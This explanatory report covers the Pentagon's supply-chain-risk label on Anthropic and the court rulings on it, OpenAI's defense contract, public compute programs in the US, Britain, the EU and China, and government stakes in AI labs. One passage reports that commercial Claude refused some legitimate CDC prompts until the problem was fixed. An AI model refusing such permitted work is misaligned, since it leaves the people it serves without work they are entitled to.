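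The same three judges upheld the label on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Both are Trump appointees. Katsas read the 2018 law as covering a company that shapes a product so that it will not do something. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The lack of a kill switch did not help Anthropic's case, because the Pentagon will need new versions of any model it uses, and Anthropic decides through training how each one behaves.

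The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. In its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and the company's campaigning for AI regulation was not a factor.

The two courts disagree about why the government acted, although Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. The main question is whether the Pentagon would have done the same to a company that refused quietly. Michael's friendly email of March 4 can support either answer. Lin took it as a sign that he did not believe Anthropic was a threat, since he would have been unlikely to seek a contract with a company he suspected of sabotage. The email fits Katsas's account just as well, because if the missing clause was the whole problem, a signed contract would have solved it. But the government undercut that explanation in Lin's court by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter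 its models regardless of what the contract said.

Lin's account seems much more convincing, at least for the government-wide ban. A missing clause in a Pentagon contract does not explain why the federal housing regulator had to stop using Claude.

The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 law was about deliberate subversion and did not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), describing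 the ruling as a new source of uncertainty for contractors.

If the ruling stands, the Pentagon will have much more leverage in negotiations with AI labs. A lab that refused a term previously expected to lose the contract, but its refusal could now also count as a supply-chain risk.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The company argues that the majority gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The request was still pending in mid-November (case history in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed decisions that favored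 the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling still stands, so civilian agencies may buy Claude.

### What the other labs agreed to

OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day of Trump's order. The company said it had secured red lines against autonomous killing and spying on Americans, the same two subjects Anthropic had fought over. But The Intercept concluded that the wording ultimately allows any use the government considers legal. If so, OpenAI accepted the condition Anthropic refused.

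In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safety measures in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken Anthropic's customer. The government has redacted too much of the contract for outsiders to determine whether he was right.

The Pentagon also wanted models that would refuse fewer requests. Labs train their models to decline some requests, such as those for help with weapons, and these refusals can interfere with legitimate government work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A military analyst who studies explosives would presumably get such refusals routinely.

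One of the OpenAI contract documents that The Intercept obtained lists "OpenAI Mission Models" as a deliverable and defines them as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that this probably meant few or no safeguards.

OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the signed agreement does not include it. Pentagon spokesman Jacob Bliss said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

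The Pentagon's account of the document was less consistent than these statements suggest. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that it was the signed contract, told the site a few hours later to disregard that confirmation, and days later said the document was not the final version. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and nothing on the document marked it as a draft. A separate paper that OpenAI and the Pentagon signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of some version with the same number. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon had provided the correct text when The Intercept published its story. The February 27 agreement has a section under the same heading, but the government has blacked out all of it.

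Both parties deny that the signed contract contains the phrase, so it may well have been removed before signing. But even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for it, which makes the draft decent evidence of what the department wants from a lab. It also suggests that a lab can still negotiate. If Evans is right, OpenAI removed a term it disliked and kept the contract, though unlike Anthropic it did so in private.

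The Pentagon has not published the terms of its May agreements with eight AI companies for classified systems, but Hegseth's January instruction would require the "any lawful use" clause in all of them. The agreements made the Pentagon less dependent on Anthropic.

### How quickly the military left

Removing Claude took hours in some offices and more than six months in others. An agency that uses a chatbot through a website can switch it off, but the Pentagon had built Claude into classified systems, including Maven. Its chief information officer gave staff 180 days, until the start of September, to remove it.

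The Pentagon narrowly missed the deadline. Vincent reports that on September 10 Michael said the move was about 90% complete and that he expected to finish by the end of the month. Maven had switched long before that. Michael said its users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He had an incentive to say so and gave no test results, but the system evidently kept working without Claude.

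Seven months is quick for the Pentagon and very short compared with a lab's computing contracts, which run for years. A lab that relied on military revenue to pay for such contracts would still owe nearly all the money after the military stopped buying from it.

The Pentagon now buys from several labs, so the next departure will be easier because the replacements will already be running on the same networks.

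The government kept some interest in Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model that it wanted to use for cyber defense, and briefed officials from several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use it. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, started using the model that month. Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. So a lab with a good enough model can work with the government again fairly soon, at least for some purposes. But Anthropic did not charge national security customers for its help with Mythos.

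### What it cost Anthropic

Anthropic's finance chief and other executives told Lin in sworn statements that, if all the measures stood, they expected revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients to fall by 50% to 100%, and total revenue for 2026 to fall by several billion dollars. Most of the expected loss was private business, since Anthropic's projected revenue from the Defense Department itself was only in the hundreds of millions.

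Some of the losses had already begun. One partner, which paid Anthropic millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which had no part in the dispute. More than a hundred business customers and some investors contacted Anthropic, worried about what might happen if they kept working with it. Defense contractors started checking where they used Claude, and many looked for ways to stop. Trade groups told the court that their members didn't know what to do about work that Claude had already helped to produce.

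Hardly any of these customers had a dispute with Anthropic, and most had no direct order to drop it, but they had their own government business to protect. As Lin noted, the Pentagon could enforce Hegseth's ban without taking anyone to court, by quietly giving its next contract to another company. A company that sells to the military can't rule that out, so dropping Claude is the cautious choice even if the ban is illegal. Several law firms gave their clients similar advice.

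Yet Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third. The government cited this kind of growth as proof that the label had done no real harm. Lin gave the argument little weight because she had blocked the measures in March, before most of the growth. She was right that the figures don't refute the sworn estimates, which assumed that every measure stayed in force. The three she blocked were in force together for only about three weeks. Nobody knows what would have happened if Google and Anthropic's other suppliers had been forced to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

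The growth does show, more narrowly, that Anthropic lost much of its defense business with little effect on its total revenue. The § 4713 label has applied since March, and over the same months the Pentagon moved most of its classified work to other labs. Even a loss of $3 billion, one reading of "several billion", would have been about 9% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year. The label would be far more serious for a lab with half its sales in defense.

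Some of the commercial damage may still be to come. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). If many do stop, the effect will appear in the fourth-quarter results at the earliest. Investors did not seem very worried in November, when they bought a record share offering from Anthropic while the Pentagon still officially classed it as a supply-chain risk.

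## National compute programs in the United States and abroad

The Pentagon pays to use models that labs have already built. Governments can also help labs build models by providing the chips. Computing is a frontier lab's largest cost, so free computing time on a public system would help in much the same way as cash. Several governments have announced large computing programs since 2023, and the most prominent is the U.S. Genesis Mission.

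### Computing time in place of cash

An hour on a state's chips is worth roughly what a lab would otherwise pay a cloud company for it. The largest machine the US government plans is Solstice, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, which will have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025). If each chip rents for $3 an hour, a year of computing on the whole machine, running day and night, would be worth about $2.6 billion, or $660 million a quarter. By comparison, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing contracts alone in the third quarter of 2026.

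Solstice could still train a single frontier model. Oak Ridge National Laboratory rates the AMD chips in its new Lux machine at 5 petaflops each (5 quadrillion operations a second) for AI training, and Blackwell chips are in the same class. At a third of peak speed, 100,000 Blackwell chips would complete 10^26 operations in about a week. California's 2025 frontier AI law starts to apply to a developer at that threshold. A run five times as large would take about five weeks.

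An AI lab would need Solstice all year, for its experiments and for serving customers as well as for that run, but national laboratories divide their machines among many scientific projects. For the run itself, the operator would have to clear other users off the machine for weeks, on a date the lab chose. The lab's software would have to work on Solstice's chips, a substantial requirement for a company like Anthropic that also trains on chips from Google and Amazon. The lab would also have to trust the site to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft by rivals.

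The Department of Energy usually gives outside scientists free time on its facilities if they intend to publish what they find. Users who want to keep their results secret normally pay the full cost. A frontier lab keeps nearly everything about its best models secret, so under these terms it would have to pay the full cost.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, to speed up science with AI. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares it to the Manhattan Project. The order puts the energy secretary in charge of building the American Science and Security Platform, which connects the national laboratories' supercomputers to cloud computing, government datasets, AI models and robotic laboratories. The president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies.

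The order requires the platform to be able to support "large-scale model training", but the intended models are for scientific fields such as materials or biology. It specifies no funding amount and makes most of the spending "subject to available appropriations", so Congress has to provide the money first. Outside partners must accept vetting, strict cybersecurity, export controls and rules that the department will write on who owns discoveries. These terms are reasonable for a chemist who wants to use a government dataset, but an AI lab might hesitate to develop its next commercial model under them.

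Companies pay much of the cost of the machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Department of Energy and AMD cut a $1 billion deal*, AMD and its partners pay for the hardware and software in the $1 billion deal for two supercomputers at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The laboratory hosts the machines, and the two sides share the computing power. The Department of Energy describes the Argonne partnership with Nvidia and Oracle in similar terms. The federal government mostly contributes a building, power and staff who know how to run supercomputers.

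These deals can be quick by government standards but slow for AI. Oak Ridge and AMD announced Lux, the first of the pair, in October 2025 and expected it within about six months. Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that it was live by late November 2026. Darío Gil, the under secretary of energy who directs the mission, has complained of a gap in the government's AI supercomputing capacity, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*.

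### What the $5 billion consists of

In July 2026 the Trump administration announced "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" to the Genesis Mission. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes contributions from more than 15 agencies, including research awards, future funding opportunities, datasets and facilities. If the full amount were instead cash for Anthropic alone, it would cover the company's costs for less than four weeks.

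UIDP's *U.S. OSTP and Genesis Mission Updates* (2026), a briefing from an association of universities and companies, gives figures for some of the agencies:

| Agency | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | over $1.2 billion | 2026 money already obligated and 2027 money planned, "aligned" with the mission |
| Department of War | over $1.5 billion | over $200 million for 2026, over $1.3 billion for 2027 |
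| National Science Foundation | up to $583 million | automated laboratories, data infrastructure, a possible dataset program |
| Department of Energy | $293 million | competition for research teams |

These items total about $3.6 billion. The largest depend at least partly on 2027 budgets, and some of the health money would presumably have gone to medical research anyway. UIDP reports that Congress had appropriated only the original $300 million for the mission and that the president had requested $1 billion for the following year. In July, the appropriated money was about a seventeenth of the headline figure.

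Congressional staff told UIDP that the rest might come from programs Congress had already funded. At a hearing that week, members cited an article in *Nature* alleging that the administration was diverting about $1.5 billion of National Science Foundation money to White House initiatives. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, referred questions about it to the foundation. Gil rejected similar reports about his own office in an interview, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Whoever is right, a scientist who loses one grant and wins another from Genesis is no better off, and total government research spending may not have grown much.

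Gil said the mission needs larger appropriations and a bipartisan law to outlast the administration, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Until Congress passes such a law, a new president could end the mission without congressional approval.

### Who gets paid

Scientists get most of the money. The first $320 million, in December 2025, went largely to national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). The department then chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications in the $293 million competition, according to E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The largest award is $60 million over three years for a project led by Idaho National Laboratory to make nuclear reactors cheaper and faster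 to develop (Nuclear News, 2026, *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*).

The department had not yet spent even these sums. In July it had selected the projects for "award negotiations", according to The Quantum Insider's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). In October it added 12 larger awards worth $159 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). MIT, Harvard, Fermilab and a fusion company lead some of these projects, which range from particle physics to geothermal reservoirs.

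A frontier lab could still earn something as a junior partner. Large teams had to include a company, and more companies took part in the 278 projects than universities or national laboratories did (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Some of those teams probably use their grants to pay for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. But even if all $293 million went to Anthropic, it would equal less than two days of the company's sales.

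More money seems to flow from AI companies to the Department of Energy than the other way. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were among 24 organizations that signed memorandums with the department in December 2025 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes its memorandum as a framework for sharing information and discussing later agreements, and does not mention payment. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in support from partners, including computing credits, access to models and some direct funding. By October, Wilkinson reports, 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion in tools and credits. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed.

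OpenAI's pledge of credits happens to equal the ceiling of its 2025 Pentagon contract and is about a hundred times what the Pentagon had obligated under that contract as of the last public record. The comparison slightly overstates OpenAI's contribution, because credits cost a lab less than their list price.

The AI labs do get something in return. OpenAI's models already run on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers from the nuclear weapons laboratories share, and more than a thousand scientists tested frontier models at an event across nine national laboratories. The AI labs learn from experts where their models fail on hard physics, and they gain a foothold with a customer that may pay later, much as they do with the $1 chatbots for civil servants. However, OpenAI still can't use Venado to train its next model.

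### The research resource and the land

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) follows the same pattern on a smaller scale. In January 2023, a federal task force proposed it as shared computing, data and software for researchers shut out of AI by its cost, and asked for $2.6 billion over six years. Congress has not provided anything close to that amount. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024 using time on existing government computers and donations from companies. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and OpenAI up to $1 million in credits. The users are mainly academics and teachers, who apply with a project. UIDP thinks the resource increasingly exists just to support Genesis.

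In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for private AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge reservation, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Developers lease the land and pay for construction, so only rich companies can use it. The government spends little and collects rent.

Leasing a former nuclear site can save a lab or its data-center builder time. Some places in the US have waits of up to seven years for a connection to the electricity grid, according to the Alexander Hamilton Society's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an essay by Benson Pham, a recent graduate. Former nuclear sites tend to have high-capacity power lines, room for a power plant and neighbors who are used to industry. A lease might be worth more than any available grant to a lab that has money but can't get electricity. But it brings in no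 revenue, and the lab still has to find billions for the building and the chips. Pham criticizes Genesis for having no way to fund private companies' growth and proposes a national consortium for AGI to fix this.

### Britain's research machines

The British government set aside £300 million in 2023 for the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers. It spent £225 million of this on Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips and opened fully in July 2025. Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge, has about a thousand Intel chips. Both machines are running, whereas many other programs have not yet produced a working computer.

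Britain's larger commitments have been less reliable. In August 2024 a new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, because its Conservative predecessor had announced them without providing the money. In June 2025 it revived the Edinburgh machine at £750 million. In its Compute Roadmap the next month, the government promised up to £2 billion for computing and a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource by 2030. That is equivalent to roughly 110,000 of Isambard's chips, or about as many chips as Solstice but of an older generation. A lab that had planned in 2024 to train a model on the Edinburgh machine would have seen the project shelved after a change of government and revived a year later, and would still be waiting to use it.

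Researchers apply for free computing time through UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, and smaller companies can also apply. The government also set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support British AI companies. That is a large sum for a start-up but less than four days of Anthropic's sales. Google DeepMind, the only frontier lab headquartered in London, is funded by Alphabet.

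### The European gigafactories

The European Union has larger plans but has built less. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced a drive to raise €200 billion for AI. Of that, €20 billion was for four or five "gigafactories", data centers with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Companies and governments submitted 76 proposals in response to a first call for interest.

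The €20 billion target combines public and private money. Under the Commission's proposal, the EU budget would pay up to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and the countries involved would at least match it. Private investors have to provide the rest, so they need customers who will pay for the computing. EU governments approved the necessary change to the law only in January 2026, and a site chosen after that is unlikely to open before 2028.

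The EU has smaller public machines, many of them part of its "AI factories", centers that combine a supercomputer with expert help. The most powerful is JUPITER at Jülich in Germany, which opened in September 2025, cost about €500 million and has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Start-ups and small companies can use the AI factories free for research and innovation, and academics apply through scientific competitions.

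The deal that Anthropic announced with Google in October 2025 is a convenient measure of a private lab's capacity. It gave Anthropic access to up to a million of Google's own AI chips, with well over a gigawatt of power coming online in 2026. Anthropic has since signed deals for considerably more capacity.

| Machine | Status | AI chips | Share of Anthropic's Google deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, UK | Running | 5,448 | 0.5% |
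| JUPITER, Germany | Running | about 24,000 | 2.4% |
| Solstice, US | Announced | 100,000 | 10% |
| One EU gigafactory | Planned | about 100,000 | 10% |

The chips differ in speed, so the shares are rough. Solstice's processors alone would draw about 120 megawatts, at 1.2 kilowatts each, and cooling and other equipment would add to that.

### Small users and large ones

Supporters of public computing usually defend it as help for universities and small firms, and the programs outside China do provide that help. At $2 an hour per chip, a year on the whole of Isambard-AI would be worth about $95 million. That is trivial for a frontier lab, about half a day of Anthropic's sales. But if 200 research groups shared the machine equally, each would get almost $500,000 of computing, which is more than most academics could ever request in a grant application and could make a doctoral student's career.

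Most of the rules also favor small users. Free computing time goes to people who publish, small companies or projects that a panel of scientists selects, and a frontier lab is rarely any of these. The public machines may also help the labs' competitors. The Department of Energy wants scientists to use Solstice and the smaller Equinox, which has 10,000 chips, to train "frontier models and reasoning models for open science". If that worked, anyone might have a free alternative to some of what the labs sell.

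Two points weaken this argument. Leases of federal land suit only big companies. Free computing for academics also gives the labs some benefits without a contract, because they can read the published research and hire students who learned to train models on Isambard. These benefits are hard to quantify but are probably worth more to the labs than the grants are. They don't help a lab that has lost its customers and has a cloud bill due within days.

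A company such as Mistral, the French developer closest to being Europe's own frontier lab, falls somewhere in between. It is small enough for a 100,000-chip gigafactory to make a real difference, and European governments badly want a local champion. But the private investors who own most of the site would presumably charge it for computing time.

### China's subsidies and shareholdings

Chinese government money reaches leading developers in several forms. The largest announced program is a national fund for new technologies that aims to invest 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over twenty years. The fund covers fields such as quantum technology and biotechnology as well as AI, although Pham presents it as a commitment to frontier AI. The central government supplied only 100 billion yuan when the fund started work in December 2025, and the fund expects local governments, state companies and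 private investors to provide the rest. A separate national AI fund, set up in January 2025, has about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion).

Chinese cities issue "compute vouchers", which pay part of a company's bill for rented computing. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) in vouchers in July 2025. Like the British and European schemes, vouchers mostly help start-ups and smaller firms, but companies can spend them at commercial data centers.

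Electricity subsidies do much more for the biggest companies. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that provinces including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centers, such as those of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, all of which develop leading models. Data centers qualify only if they use Chinese chips. These need more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, so part of the subsidy only offsets the extra cost of running the chips the government wants companies to use.

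China's industry ministry counted 788 exaflops of public and private AI computing capacity in mid-2025. If the ministry used the common 16-bit measure, that equals about 800,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard in 2023. But the capacity is spread over hundreds of sites with mixed hardware, which doesn't help a lab that needs tens of thousands of matching chips in one place. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2025 that many of the new data centers, some with local government backing, stood largely unused. Local officials still had good reason to build them, because a data center counts as investment even if nobody rents it.

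State funds also own shares in developers, and these investments are the closest the state has come to covering a lab's expenses. In March 2025, funds and companies owned by three cities invested about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) in Zhipu, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Hangzhou provided more than half, and Zhuhai and Chengdu provided the rest. In the first half of that year, Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan and received only 191 million from customers. The cities' investment equaled about three quarters of that loss and was about nine times the customer revenue.

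City investors of this kind usually want the company to bring an office, jobs or AI services to their area, which is a lighter demand than "any lawful use". But a company with three cities among its shareholders must please three sets of officials and can't easily refuse their requests.

The larger Chinese developers have mainly used private money. DeepSeek developed inside a hedge fund. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than six times the size of the national AI fund. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that private investment in AI was 23 times higher in the US than in China, while the performance gap between the two countries' best models had fallen below three percent (TNW's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Chinese state funding makes up some of the difference in investment, but the private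 investment figure leaves out both state funds and what Alibaba spends from its own profits. Chinese labs also spend less because they can learn from what American labs publish and sell.

China is therefore an exception mainly for mid-sized developers, which are large enough to interest city governments but cannot afford their own chips. Even Zhipu did not rely on city funding for long. Its Hong Kong listing in January 2026 raised about $560 million, more than twice what Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu had invested.

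## Governments as shareholders: Gulf funds, Intel and the OpenAI proposal

News reports use the term "government stake" for deals that bring companies different amounts of new money. The Chinese cities that own part of Zhipu paid cash for their shares, as did state funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore in much larger funding rounds at American labs. When a state fund buys new shares, the lab gets new money. The US government got its shares in the chipmaker Intel by converting grants it had already promised, so Intel was already due most of the money it received. In 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Senator Bernie Sanders each proposed that AI companies hand over shares to the public for nothing.

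### State funds that pay cash

When a lab sells new shares to a state fund, it can spend the money on whatever it likes, and existing shareholders then own a slightly smaller part of the company. No legislature has to vote on the payment, and the lab has no milestones to meet.

The lab gets no money if the fund buys shares from an existing owner instead. In March 2024 a company linked to Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's main state investors, paid about $500 million for Anthropic shares that had belonged to the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX, and the money went to FTX's creditors. Now that Anthropic is listed on Nasdaq, any government can buy its shares on the market, but Anthropic will receive money only when it issues new ones.

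State funds have taken part in most of the large private rounds since late 2024:

| Round | Size | State-owned or state-backed investors include |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2024 | $6.6 billion | MGX |
| xAI, December 2024 | $6 billion | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority, Oman Investment Authority |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13 billion | GIC, Qatar Investment Authority |
| xAI, January 2026 | $20 billion | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority, Humain |
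| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | GIC, MGX, Qatar Investment Authority, Temasek |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | MGX |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | GIC, MGX, Qatar Investment Authority, Temasek |

MGX is Abu Dhabi's technology investment company, GIC and Temasek belong to Singapore, and Humain is a Saudi state AI company. GIC, the most prominent of these at Anthropic, led the February round with Coatue at a $380 billion valuation (GIC (2026)) and was one of six co-leaders in May. Qatar's fund joined all three Anthropic rounds, according to Zawya.

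The announcements rarely give the size of each fund's investment, though Humain said it put $3 billion into xAI. The seven rounds raised about $263 billion. If state funds supplied a tenth of that, which is only a guess, they invested about $26 billion over twenty months, about as much as OpenAI and Anthropic together now spend in two months.

A few AI labs could use up even the Gulf funds' money. According to Zawya, Qatar's fund manages more than $580 billion. That is less than two thirds of what Anthropic has committed to spend, and no fund would put everything into one company.

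State funds invest quickly. GIC and Qatar invested in Anthropic three times in about nine months, while a US agency would still be drafting its budget request after that long. But a fund can decline to join the next round. Gulf money is still important to OpenAI, since investors from the United Arab Emirates are among the leaders of its current round.

Anthropic has needed government investment less since its public offering. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private share sale to seven technology companies, and about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 30. GIC plans to stay invested (CNA, *GIC, one of Anthropic's largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO*, 2026).

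### Few votes, some influence

These funds have little formal power over the labs. Anthropic says its Class N shares, which carry no ordinary votes, belong mainly to "strategic business partners". Amazon and Google hold their stakes, 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, as Class N shares. A purely financial investor such as GIC presumably has ordinary shares with one vote each. But the founders can outvote all the ordinary shares together, and Zinner notes that the general shareholder vote elects only three of the seven directors.

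At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the whole board. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so xAI's investors became minority shareholders in a company that Elon Musk controls. US law also gives foreign funds a reason to stay passive, because the federal committee that reviews foreign investment can examine even a small stake in a sensitive technology company if the stake comes with a board seat or access to confidential technical information.

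A fund can have influence even without votes, as Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff in July 2025. In an internal message that *Wired* obtained, he said the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar even though this would "enrich dictators". He had previously argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on" (The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*).

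Amodei's main argument was that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without access to it. He wanted purely financial deals and opposed building the largest data centers in the Gulf, because chips on a state's territory give it a kind of power that shares do not. He also saw a danger in the financial deals, since an investor that might join the next round has some soft power over a company that needs the money, even if neither side mentions it.

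That danger seems real, and it would not show up in a contract. It is probably greatest for a lab that loses money and has to raise more every few months, which today describes OpenAI much better than Anthropic. OpenAI has also gone further than Amodei wanted to. In May 2025, seven months after MGX first invested, OpenAI announced a large data center in Abu Dhabi with G42, a local AI company that has the same chairman as MGX. Abu Dhabi thus got computing capacity on its own soil as well as shares. Outsiders cannot tell whether one was a condition of the other.

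### Intel: grants become shares

The CHIPS Act, a 2022 law, pays companies to build chip factories in the United States. By August 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion under it and was still due $5.7 billion, plus $3.2 billion for a program to make secure chips for the military. The Trump administration agreed to pay the remaining $8.9 billion in exchange for about 433 million new shares at $20.47 each, a stake of about 9.9%. The market price on the day of the agreement was $24.80.

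Intel therefore gave up 9.9% of its shares for money it had already expected to receive for building factories. In return, it got the $5.7 billion within days, without first having to reach the construction milestones in the old agreement, and the government dropped its right to reclaim earlier grants or share in the profits from them. Both changes were valuable to a company short of cash, but probably not worth the shares it gave up.

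The government took no board seat at Intel and agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factory business. Selling the factories could therefore dilute the other shareholders, which gives the government some influence over Intel's strategy without needing a vote.

By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen nearly 400%, during a broad rally in chip stocks, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. The government's stake was then worth more than $40 billion. Intel received none of the gain on that stake because it had already sold the shares. A lab that sold its government a stake before a boom would also miss the gain on those shares.

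The administration evidently liked the result. The Cato Institute estimates that the administration holds stakes in roughly 20 private companies, including mining and quantum computing firms (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

The method would be hard to use with AI labs, because the government owes them almost nothing that it could convert into shares. If the Pentagon converted the unspent part of OpenAI's $200 million contract ceiling at the company's current valuation, it would own about 0.016% of OpenAI. A larger purchase would need new money from Congress. Even a payment as large as the one Intel received would cover Anthropic's costs for only six or seven weeks.

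### OpenAI's 5% and Sanders's 50%

Altman first suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025. OpenAI put a version of the idea in writing in April 2026, when it proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and share the gains with citizens. On July 2 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. Altman wanted every leading US lab to contribute the same proportion to a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend.

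A 5% stake in OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. At the current round's $1.25 trillion valuation, it would be worth $62.5 billion.

These are large sums, but OpenAI would be giving them to the government. To provide a 5% stake, it would issue about one new share for every 19 that exist, and its bank balance would not change. It would also lose the chance to sell those shares to investors. At the current valuation, which is optimistic for so large a sale, they would raise enough to cover nine months of OpenAI's costs.

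In return, a lab would get goodwill. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the idea looked like a "political move" to win favor with the administration. That could still be valuable to a company whose next release depends on officials. But a lab can't pay its cloud bills with goodwill or rely on it after the next election.

On June 5, Trump said of the American public, "You make them a partnership in this revolution," and added that it "would be a beautiful thing." He told reporters he had spoken to all the companies about the idea, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026). However, Quartz reported that Anthropic was not talking to the administration about providing shares, and that the version under consideration was voluntary.

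Sanders's version is compulsory. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, announced on June 2, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The fund would have votes and board seats. An independent commission would run it and could block decisions that hurt the public, according to *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026). These powers would bring the state close to taking over the companies.

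His office expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion, enough for a first yearly dividend of $1,000 per person. Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic were together worth about $0.9 trillion at their June valuations, so most of the $7 trillion must come from much larger technology companies.

The bill would probably reduce the money available to a frontier lab. If a company doubled its number of shares and gave the new ones to the state, each old share would be worth roughly half as much. Even if the law described the tax as a one-time event, investors would fear a repeat and would pay less in the lab's next funding round or stay away. OpenAI, for one, still needs investors to cover its losses.

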